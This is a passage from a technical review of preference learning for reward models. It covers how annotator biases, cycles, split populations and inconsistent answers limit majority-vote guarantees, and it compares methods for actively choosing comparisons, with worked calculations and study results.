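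Suppose 60% of annotators accept an answer that contains a plausible falsehood. Then h\* accepts it too, and a learner that rejects it makes an error. A developer who wants the answer rejected is using a different standard, such as what annotators would choose if they checked every claim, or what experts or the model's users would choose. More votes bring a learner closer to the majority answer, which helps only to the extent that the majority answer meets the developer's standard.

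### Mistakes that one person repeats

An annotator who misunderstands a point of tax law will probably prefer the wrong answer again when asked again. Asking that person 61 times is no better than asking once. The guarantee for voting on comparisons therefore holds when errors persist only if each vote comes from a different annotator.

A learner can approximately sort a list even if repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each pair's fixed answer is wrong with probability at most p, and that errors on different pairs are independent. No algorithm can then reliably recover the exact order. The paper's algorithm, RiffleSort, puts every item in a list of n items within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position, and the average displacement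 doesn't grow with n. It estimates where new items belong in a sorted list, inserts them in batches that double the list's length, and re-sorts locally after each batch.

RiffleSort needs on the order of n log n steps, the same order as sorting without errors. The sort by Braverman and Mossel, which Hopkins and colleagues use, achieves similar accuracy, but the known bound on its running time is a power of n, with an exponent of about 270,000 for p = 10%.

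These small displacements do little harm to a classifier, because only items within about log n places of the threshold can end up on the wrong side, and their share of the list shrinks as the list grows.

However, RiffleSort requires p to be below 25% if every pair has the same error rate, and below about 9% if the rate can vary freely between pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, error rates exceed both limits on the closest pairs, where annotators are wrong almost half the time. Human errors on different pairs are also often not independent. For example, someone who dislikes bullet points will misjudge many of the pairs that contain them. Hopkins and colleagues' guarantee for Massart noise also allows persistent errors, but it relies on other items to check each answer, and such a preference distorts those checks too.

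### Tastes that most annotators share

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If each respondent has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of 61 respondents is wrong about 94% of the time.

Shared tastes for length, flattery or neat formatting can have the same effect on preference data. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows why a reward model wouldn't reveal the problem. Let R_i be the true quality of response i and b_i a bonus that annotators give it for its format. If the log odds of preferring i to j are

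β(R_i − R_j) + b_i − b_j,

then the score βR_i + b_i fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With β = 1, suppose response A has a quality of 1 and no bonus, while B has a quality of 0.5 and a bonus of 1. Annotators prefer B 62% of the time, and a reward model that learns to score B above A predicts their choices perfectly.

We calculated the effect ourselves for the earlier example, where true scores are spread evenly between −3 and 3 and answers above 0 are acceptable. Suppose half of the answers at every quality level are neatly formatted, and annotators score those answers 1 point too high. Unlimited votes remove the random errors, but ν′ is still 1 in 144, or 0.7%. The best threshold on the annotators' score mislabels one answer in twelve, which equals √ν′, the largest loss that Xu and colleagues' theorem allows.

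ADGAC's theorem holds only if systematic errors are rare. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, errors from this preference for formatting are about 14 times as common as the theorem allows, even before we include the constant C.

The example assumes that the taste for neat formatting does not affect the labels. If the people who label answers share that taste, h\* shifts to reward formatting too, and the comparisons agree with it. Every guarantee then still holds, but the learned classifier rewards formatting.

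### Checking the majority against trusted answers

When most annotators may be wrong, a learner needs information from outside the crowd. In the method of Awasthi and colleagues, the learner asks a trusted source a few questions. Zeng and Shen extend this method to crowds in which a reliable minority sometimes makes mistakes. The other annotators may give any answer.

For example, suppose 80% of annotators are unreliable and the other 20% are wrong at most 1% of the time. Then at most 80% + 1% × 20% = 80.2% of annotators can be wrong on a vote, so any larger majority must be right. If the majority is no larger than 80.2%, the learner can ask the trusted source and drop the annotators who answered incorrectly.

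Zeng and Shen prove that this works for comparisons as well as labels. The number of trusted answers needed depends on the share of reliable annotators but not on the size of the dataset, and the number of ordinary labels needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. However, the reliable minority must be very accurate. If they make up 20% of annotators, they must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time.

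This approach suits factual errors, which an expert or a reference work can correct. It is harder to name a trusted source on how warm or detailed an answer should be. The approach also can't find a reliable minority of annotators if they all share the same taste.

### Differences that annotators overlook

A majority can also go wrong because annotators don't notice what matters. A fluent answer may contain a subtle error that takes ten minutes to find. Xing models the log odds of preferring response 1 to response 0 as

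η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that the annotator would see after careful thought, β ≥ 0 is the attention the pair receives, and η is a default preference, for instance for the first response or the longer one. A pair with Δ = 2 and β = 0.05 produces the same votes as a pair with Δ = 0.1 and β = 1, apart from any default. In the first case one response is much better but annotators rarely see why, and in the second the responses really are close.

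The number of votes needed to find the better response grows with 1/(βΔ)². To get the right answer 95% of the time, both pairs need at least 324 votes. If β = 0, no number of votes is enough. Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't help unless it also leads annotators to give them more attention.

If attention varies from pair to pair, there may be no scores that fit the data. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared responses. Equal attention with no defaults meets this condition because it multiplies all the true gaps by the same number. When the condition fails, fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces a compromise. If preferences are weak, this is approximately the set of scores whose gaps are closest to the observed log odds, with more weight on pairs that annotators compared more often.

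This compromise can reverse the order of two responses even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's flaw is obvious next to B. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B.

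In this example, a learner that takes a majority vote on each pair and then sorts still gets the correct order. A learner that ranks responses by win rate wrongly puts B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. When attention is uneven, voting is still guaranteed to give the correct order as long as each majority is right, but reward models are no longer guaranteed to recover the true gaps from enough data.

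More votes can't separate quality from attention and defaults. Xing shows that, for any set of quality scores, some choice of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. Other measurements, such as response time, might help. In an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of tilted bars, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One could infer almost nothing about the size of the difference from the choices alone. How strongly choices depended on the difference varied sixfold between people, so unequal β is realistic, at least for judging angles.

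### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. If every pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on each pair.

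The best recent evidence on cycles concerns whole language models rather than single responses. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Cycles, which no score can represent, accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008).

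This is a small departure from the Bradley–Terry model, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The test also detects log odds that don't add up, as in the example with uneven attention, which can happen without any cycle of majorities. Pooling votes across prompts and people could also produce such log odds. The data therefore don't show that majority preferences between responses often form cycles.

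Cycles undermine the methods of Kane and colleagues and of Hopkins and colleagues, which deduce labels from an underlying score. ADGAC doesn't need such a score and tolerates cycles if ν′ stays within its limit. A cycle among three acceptable answers doesn't count towards ν′. But a reward model that has to rank those three answers has no correct order to learn from majority preferences.

### Two groups behind one split

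Suppose 55% of annotators always prefer a brief answer to a question and 45% always prefer a thorough one. A Bradley–Terry model assigns the pair a reward gap of 0.20, the same gap it would assign if every annotator found the two answers almost equally good. The table shows how often a majority vote favours the brief answer.

| Number of annotators | Majority favours the brief answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
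| 25 | 69% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

With 1,001 votes, the result almost certainly shows which group of annotators is larger, but it doesn't show that one answer is better for everyone. If 45% of the annotators another company recruits prefer brief answers, 1,001 of their votes will almost certainly favour the thorough answer.

Asking the same people again can't change the split, but it can show what caused it. If there are two groups with firm views, everyone repeats their first answer. If everyone is close to indifferent and decides afresh each time, only 50.5% repeat it. Datasets that record who gave each vote can also show whether the same people agree with each other on other questions.

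A 2024 survey of young Malaysians, discussed in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a real split of this kind. Nationally, 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment, so the near-even total doesn't mean that young Malaysians are indifferent.

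All the guarantees for Tsybakov noise can still hold in a mixed population, because a 55% majority's preference counts as the truth, but they don't extend to the minority. A learner can match the pooled h\* perfectly and still be wrong, by the minority's standard, on every question that divides the two groups. Methods that learn from a crowd may also drop one group entirely, since they treat whichever group's taste differs from the trusted source's as unreliable, even if that group is the majority.

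### Experts and crowdworkers

The choice of annotators may therefore decide which response wins. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The figure was similar on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of 246 cases, but the two groups there were the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited.

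Four people from a single population would sometimes split this way too, so these figures don't show that the groups have different preferences. If preference probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and nobody declared a tie, two pairs of annotators who each agreed internally would contradict each other 14% of the time. Jha reports no comparable figure for two pairs of annotators from the same group. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all MultiPref response pairs.

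There is better evidence that three language models judged the same pairs more like the crowdworkers than like the experts. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha doesn't know why. One untested possibility is that developers trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences.

Switching from crowdworkers to experts did not change the ranking of MultiPref's six language models, but it changed their win rates by up to 2.8 points. Jha estimates that a shift of this size would have an 86% chance of changing a ranking of ten models. Win rates are averages, so they hide many disagreements over the single pairs that reward models train on. Jha expects the choice of annotators to affect reward models too, but didn't train any.

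### Answers without a preference behind them

Non-attitudes are answers people give when they have no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 100. When the same person rated nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

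Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which identical exchanges received conflicting ratings. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, someone might rate a neutral reply about a celebrity highly for its balance one day and mark it down as evasive the next. These counts cover only conflicting ratings, so they don't show how often people lack a real preference overall.

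Wording also affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

If people without a preference choose at random, they create exact ties, which violate the Tsybakov condition. If wording or layout pushes them all toward the same answer, the result looks like a real majority. The guarantees still hold in that case, but the learner fits the effect of the wording or layout instead of a preference. ADGAC presents items in random order, which removes only the influence of order.

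Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotator inconsistency shifts results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

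Annotators can each answer consistently and still apply different standards. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When they disagree for this reason, clearer instructions would help more than further votes.

### Several acceptable answers

Choosing one winner can hide that several answers are good. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. Both 1957 and 1963 are good answers, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

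Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three of them judged each prompt's three responses, and each could accept any number. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three accepted two or more responses. A method that keeps only the response that the most people accepted would discard the others.

The 79% alone doesn't show that people judged by different cultural standards. Participants accepted 65% of responses overall, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some rejected alternatives reflected coherent local or practical considerations.

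This objection applies more to ranking than to classification. A classifier can accept both of the answers 1957 and 1963, and a reward model can give them equal scores. Information is lost when a team records only the winner of each comparison, or when training pushes a language model towards whichever answer scores slightly higher.

### How much disagreement is error

Many prompts do have a shared standard, which supports the usual assumption. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check how often annotators depart from an explicit standard. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The pairs came from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

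The principles didn't conflict on about 80–85% of pairs, including those where none favoured either response. When at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, human annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. If the principles are a fair standard, these choices are errors rather than legitimate differences of opinion.

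That conclusion depends on GPT-4o applying the principles correctly. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contradicted the agreed principles 7–16% of the time across the two datasets, less often than the human annotators did. This suggests that the standard isn't specific to GPT-4o, although the three models may share biases. The 80–85% figure also overstates how often a shared standard exists, because it includes pairs on which every principle was neutral.

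Even if most of these departures are errors, training a reward model on many annotators' choices may not remove them, although it would largely average out random ones. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on each dataset. On HH-RLHF, the models contradicted the agreed principles 22–23% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the annotators. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models did so 13–14% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the annotators. Some of the models' contradictions may be their own mistakes or GPT-4o's. But the small reduction suggests that many annotator errors follow patterns a reward model can learn. Collecting more comparisons from the same kind of annotators would then reinforce those patterns.

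## Sample savings proved and measured for reward models

Even when the majority is right about every pair, near-ties slow a reward model's learning. A team can collect data with fewer near-ties, or choose pairs so that each answer gives the model more information. Theorists have proved savings for both approaches. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also measure the savings, but with simulated or previously recorded answers.

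### What clear preferences save without choosing questions

Luo and colleagues measure a reward model by its regret, the average true reward lost by picking the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. A model can get many scores wrong and still have zero regret, as long as it ranks the best response first. If few prompts have a close runner-up, small errors in the scores rarely change the pick.

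Let E be the reward model's mean squared error, summed over the possible responses. Under the margin condition with α = 1/κ′, Luo and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ c · E^(1/(3−2α)).

The exponent is 1/3 with no margin condition and 1/2 at α = 1/2, the Bradley–Terry value. It approaches 1 as α approaches 1 and near-ties disappear. The result holds regardless of how the developer trains the reward model.

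A simpler argument, not in their paper, gives faster rates. If the model's scores for the best response and for its pick are each off by at most e, the pick can be at most 2e worse than the best. Regret is therefore at most proportional to the typical error, E^(1/2), with no condition on near-ties. Adding the margin condition to this argument gives E^(1/(2−α)). The table compares the two for E = 0.01, ignoring constants.

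| α | κ′ | Exponent in Luo and colleagues | Regret | Exponent from the simpler argument | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | none | 1/3 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.05 |
| near 1 | near 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The condition roughly halves regret at κ′ = 2 by either calculation. When preferences are as clear as possible, it cuts regret by a factor of 10, rather than the factor of 22 calculated from the published exponents.

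Even when preferences are clear, a complex reward can still require a lot of data. For a neural network trained on N comparisons, the bound on regret falls like N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))), where d is the number of input features, β measures how smooth the true reward is, and α is larger when preferences are clearer. With d = 10 and β = 2, halving the bound takes about 2 million times as much data with no margin condition (α = 0), 16,000 times as much at α = 1/2, and 128 times as much for α near 1. With d = 100, the figure for α near 1 rises to 2^52. These figures come from upper bounds that hold for any reward of the given smoothness, and language models may supply features that make the reward much simpler.

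Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten features, two responses per prompt and 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the pairs with random values between 40% and 60%. As this share grew, regret on clean test data rose and varied more between runs.

They conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs, but they did not compare filtered data with unfiltered data. The redrawn pairs also differ from real near-ties, because they kept their original reward gaps, which were often large, and about half of the new probabilities favoured the worse response. The simulation shows that labels unrelated to the reward do harm, but it doesn't show what developers should do with honest votes on close pairs.

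### Learning a linear reward from random or chosen pairs

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study rewards that are a weighted sum of m known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. As in reward modelling, they treat each comparison as a label for the difference between two feature vectors. The learner tries either to predict the true order of new pairs or to recover the weights.

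| Goal and answers | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the order, no noise | About m/ε comparisons | Earlier methods for halfspaces apply |
| Predict the order, noisy answers | Exponential in 1/ε for some data, polynomial for well-behaved data | Earlier methods apply under Tsybakov noise |
| Recover the weights, no noise | Impossible for some data | About m · log(√m/ε) comparisons |
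| Recover the weights, Bradley–Terry noise | About m/ε² comparisons, if pairs vary enough in every direction | Many repeats of each question |

The exponential result comes from a dataset that repeats one near-tied pair. If answers are right with probability 1/2 + e^(−1/ε), then for ε = 0.1 the learner needs on the order of 500 million answers to rank that pair. A Tsybakov condition excludes such datasets. Ge and colleagues show that if the features are also spread out and have thin tails, the number of comparisons is polynomial in m and 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to κ′. The constant in that exponent is unspecified, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many comparisons are needed.

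Noise can help a learner estimate the reward weights. Suppose one response in every pair is better on every feature. Error-free annotators always choose it, whatever the weights are, so their answers contain no information about the weights. Answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model do, because the learner can use win rates to estimate the reward gaps between responses, and use those gaps to estimate the weights.

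If the learner can choose its pairs and the answers are always right, it can find each weight by binary search. With ten features (m = 10), about 80 questions bring the estimated weights to within ε = 0.01 of the true ones. When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues repeat every question and take the majority answer. The number of repeats is on the order of 1/(p₀ − 1/2)², where p₀ is the probability of a right answer when the gap between the two options is ε/√(m−1). In the same example, under the Bradley–Terry model, each question needs about 1.4 million repeats, whereas the m/ε² bound for random pairs gives only 100,000 comparisons in total. The proved bounds therefore show no saving from choosing pairs in this case, provided that random pairs vary enough.

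The method also needs a new annotator for each repeat. It requires pairs of responses whose features differ by an exact amount, and nobody can write such pairs.

### Choosing pairs to settle their order

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts from a fixed pool of response pairs, as a real annotation project would. Each pair has a vector z of feature differences, and its reward gap is z·θ for unknown weights θ. The learner must identify the better response in every pair, given by the sign of the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ. Annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

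Standard methods of experimental design try to estimate every gap equally precisely. But a learner that only needs the sign can tolerate a large error on a large gap. Zhao and Jun therefore divide by the gap. If the learner spends a share λ_z of its questions on pair z, their objective is to choose the shares that minimise

max over z of zᵀH⁻¹z / (z·θ)², where H = Σ λ_z · p_z(1 − p_z) · zzᵀ

and p_z is the probability that annotators prefer the first response. The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap per question asked. The minimum, ρ\*, measures how hard the pool is.

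θ is unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights, sets aside pairs whose gap is clearly not zero, and designs the next round for the rest. At the end, it repeats all the queries and fits the final model to the new answers alone, because the guarantee requires queries that don't depend on the answers used to fit the model.

Up to logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of questions is ρ\*. Zhao and Jun also prove that ρ\* is close to the best possible. If no true gap exceeds 3, any method that is reliable for all weights needs at least about 0.36 · ρ\* · log(1/(2.4δ)) questions on average.

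However, the full bound has other terms that can dominate. For 100 pairs with 15 features and δ = 0.05, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives about five million answers. The version Zhao and Jun tested uses 75 warm-up answers and doesn't have the guarantee.

For example, suppose each of d pairs depends on its own feature, and d − 1 pairs have a gap of 1 while one has a gap of ε. A method that estimates all gaps equally well needs on the order of d/ε² questions, while a greedy method that Zhao and Jun also propose needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 instead of 10,000. As in ADGAC, the noise term is added to d instead of multiplied by it.

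This example has only one close pair. Bradley–Terry data typically have κ′ = 2, with gaps spread evenly down to zero. We can imitate this with 100 pairs whose gaps are 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The same formula gives about a million questions for equal precision and about 16,000 for the greedy method. The saving is still large, but 10,000 of the greedy method's questions go to the closest pair, on which annotators split 50.25 to 49.75. A learner that could leave the five closest pairs undecided would need only about 1,700 questions.

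Zhao and Jun assume that the smallest gap is above zero. For a fixed pool under the Bradley–Terry model, this amounts to assuming Massart noise. Their bound becomes infinite if any pair is exactly tied.

### Whether to ask about near-ties or drop them

In Zhao and Jun's theory, most questions go to the pairs that annotators find hardest to order. Developers often discard those pairs, a practice Luo and colleagues support. Whether it is better to ask about a close pair or discard it depends on what the reward model is for, why the pair is close, and what drives the votes on it.

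If the goal is to pick good responses, the order of a near-tied pair hardly matters. Getting the five closest pairs wrong in the example of 100 would lower the reward by 0.0015 per pair on average, while ordering them correctly takes 90% of the questions. A team needs that precision only if it must order every pair correctly, for example when it uses the model to rank products that differ slightly.

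A near-tie between two almost identical responses also gives little information about what people value. Suppose the reward depends on one feature with an unknown weight, and two responses differ by x on that feature. The Fisher information that one answer gives about the weight is x² · p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the better response. This is zero when x is zero and peaks when p is 92%, where it is about 44 times higher than for a pair on which annotators split 55 to 45.

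With several features, a pair can be close because large differences cancel out. For example, one response might be much more thorough and the other much easier to read. An even split on that pair is useful because it shows how people trade thoroughness against readability. Selecting pairs only by how close the vote is likely to be doesn't distinguish such a pair from two nearly identical responses.

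Zhao and Jun demonstrate the problem in a synthetic experiment with 60 pairs whose gaps were at least 0.61 and 40 whose gaps were below 0.1. The 40 close pairs all differed in nearly the same way. They compared their method with five others by how many pairs' signs each could establish with confidence after about 10,000 and 20,000 answers. Their method did best. Uncertainty sampling, which always asks about the pair with the smallest estimated gap, did much worse than every other method because it kept asking about the 40 close pairs and learned little about the rest.

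If the Bradley–Terry model is right, keeping only pairs with unanimous votes is wasteful, because a team usually pays for the votes before it discards a pair. If a team collects three votes per pair and annotators prefer the better response with probability p, the odds that a kept pair favours that response are p³ to (1 − p)³. The filter therefore triples every reward gap under the model but doesn't change any order. Spending the same three votes on three different pairs, without a filter, would give a third more information near an exact tie and almost seven times as much at an 80–20 split. These figures are our own calculation and assume pairs with similar feature differences.

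The case for dropping near-ties depends on the model being wrong. Suppose annotators give neatly formatted responses a bonus of 0.2. The bonus can reverse the majority only when the true gap is below 0.2, so only near-ties can have wrong majorities. A learner that concentrates on near-ties will collect a disproportionate share of these errors, and asking more people won't correct them. The same applies when annotators have no real preference and respond to the layout.

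Asking about near-ties is therefore right when the team has reason to trust the majority and either the order of the responses matters or the near-ties reveal a trade-off. Dropping them is right when small biases probably decide the votes, or when the team has only one vote per pair and mainly wants to avoid bad responses. Dropping them saves money only if the team can predict which pairs are close before paying for the votes.

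A team can also construct pairs with wide gaps. In best-of-N data, someone picks the best of N responses to a prompt, and the team pairs it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that this creates a trade-off. For a simplified version in which the rejected response is a separate random draw, they show that the fitted reward is exactly (N − 1) · log F plus a constant, where F is the share of responses that are worse.

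In such a dataset, a response at the 90th percentile beats a median one in 64% of their comparisons when N = 2 and in 98% when N = 8. But the share of pairs in which both responses are below the median falls from 12.5% to 0.2%, so a model trained on a limited sample learns little about how to order weak responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the bottleneck. Luo and colleagues' error bound similarly becomes useless if some responses are hardly ever compared.

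This analysis assumes that whoever picks the best response never makes a mistake. Reading eight responses is also far more work for human annotators than reading two. Because the fitted gaps grow with N, they no longer measure how strongly people prefer one response to another.

### Selection experiments and the source of their answers

Shen and colleagues apply Fisher information to reward models. Using the model's last-layer features, they compute how much information a batch of comparisons would give about the final weights, and choose the batch that maximises the determinant of that information matrix. This approach, called D-optimal design, favours pairs that differ in varied ways and whose outcomes aren't already nearly certain.

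Researchers tested eight methods for choosing comparisons, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design and a variant that accounts for earlier comparisons ranked responses better than the other six methods, picked better responses from sets of 500, and varied less between runs. Both worked better when the researchers retrained the model after every 125 comparisons instead of every 1,000. Existing reward models judged all the comparisons.

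Zhao and Jun tested their greedy method on the same Anthropic data but used the human choices recorded there. The method asks about the pair with the largest value of

(margin of error of the estimated gap) − (size of the estimated gap).

The greedy method skips a pair when the size of the gap is uncertain but the gap is clearly positive. The researchers kept a small language model's features fixed and trained only the final layer, adding 50 comparisons at a time over 50 runs. Models trained on the greedy method's selections predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using random selection or four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up.

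The trained models also picked the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks and favoured the greedy method over all five alternatives at three budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report the largest saving. They borrow the Swiss system from chess, in which players meet opponents with similar scores, and pair items whose comparison is hardest to predict. In simulations with 100 items, their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' true values more accurately than their method did.

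Choosing better pairs probably can't explain a sevenfold saving. With the spread of values in this simulation, a comparison between two equal items gives at most about one and a half times as much information as one between two random items. Much of the saving may come from how the study fitted the Bradley–Terry model or treated ties, which made up as many as a third of the outcomes for equal items. The method also scores a fixed list of items and doesn't learn to score new responses. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also tried ranking by Quicksort, which ADGAC uses, but left it out of their figures because it did so poorly.

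In the most recent comparison on real votes, random selection predicts human choices about as well as the best methods. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 49,635 recorded comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Each method chose 256 to 1,024 comparisons for a language-model judge to answer and received 32 to 512 human votes. The results are averages over 17 judges, 15 budget combinations and 15 random splits of the data. The paper measures regret against a reward model fitted to other human votes from the same archive.

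| How the method selects comparisons | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Closest predicted split | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Random selection slightly beats D-optimal design on accuracy and is within 0.05 percentage points of the best method, but D-optimal design does twice as well as random selection on regret. The two measures can disagree because regret gives more weight to errors that change which responses a language model would produce. However, the regret figures depend on a fitted model of human preferences, while the accuracy figures use actual votes. Selecting the closest pairs does worse on both measures than collecting no new data.

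None of these experiments asked people new questions.

| Study | Source of the answers | Result for the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Simulated by reward models | Better than six other methods |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Simulated from a formula | Under 2,500 comparisons, against over 17,500 for random pairs |
| Zhao and Jun | One recorded human choice per pair | More accurate than random selection |
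| Du and colleagues | Recorded human votes and judge outputs | 58.27% accuracy, against 58.22% for random selection |

Simulated answers from a reward model follow a single consistent score, so they leave out mistakes that annotators share, cyclic preferences, and answers from people with no real opinion. Recorded votes include these, but a learner limited to them can't ask about a pair again or put a new pair to annotators. Wu's study of the Anthropic data showed that the votes used for testing are also noisy, so small differences in accuracy on them mean little.

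Recorded votes also can't show how annotators react to being given selected pairs. Annotators who see one close call after another may tire or pay less attention, which would make their answers noisier than the recorded ones. Measuring this would require a live experiment that gives some annotators selected pairs and others random pairs, with the same time budget.

### When selection magnifies a judge's bias

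Du and colleagues also explain how active selection can make a biased judge more harmful. Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for longer answers by 10 percentage points on coding questions and understates it by 10 points on casual ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the errors cancel, and a check on random data shows no overall length bias. But if the learner takes 80% of its comparisons from coding questions because it rates them as more informative, the judge overstates the preference by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. A reward model that applies one weight for length to all questions will learn this error.

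In general, the harm depends on the product of the judge's error and the difference in features, averaged over the selected pairs. Selection changes that average. Calibrating the judge on random data doesn't prevent this, because the calibration may not hold for the pairs the learner selects. Selection could increase or reduce the bias, and a learner that ignores the judge's errors can't tell which.

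Du and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the bias along with the reward. They model the judge's log odds as the human reward gap plus a bias term, which depends on features learned from past disagreements between judges and people. Some comparisons that seem informative about the reward are equally informative about the bias, so an answer doesn't show which of the two caused it. If A is the information about the reward when the bias is known, D the information about the bias, and C the overlap between them, the information that remains is

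A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

One method selects comparisons to maximise what remains after an adjustment for bias, with more weight on the parts of the reward that affect a language model's choices. In a Chatbot Arena experiment, it lowered regret by 29% compared with the same method without the adjustment.

The adjustment depends on having enough past data. All the methods in that experiment could use 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge answers, which don't count towards the budgets of at most 512 human votes. In a simulation with 960 new judge answers, the adjusted method did worse than the unadjusted one when it had much less past data than new data, about as well when the amounts were equal, and better when it had twice as much past data. A team that uses a judge because it has few human votes may therefore be unable to correct the judge's bias this way.

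The experiments cover only language-model judges, but the same calculation applies to people. If a crowd's taste for formatting differs from what the developer wants, selection can strengthen or weaken that taste's effect on the reward model. Random selection at least keeps the bias at the level one would measure on random data.

### How reward grows with the number of comparisons

A saving in comparisons is worth only as much as the reward that those comparisons would have bought. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate this return. They consider a developer who trains a reward model on M comparisons and then uses it to improve a language model. K measures how far the improved model's behaviour moves from the original, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation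 s, the average gain in true reward is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part that depends on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is only about s · √(2 log n) above the mean, so even perfect knowledge of 2M responses brings a limited gain. Moving the language model further than K ≈ log(pM) brings no more true reward and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

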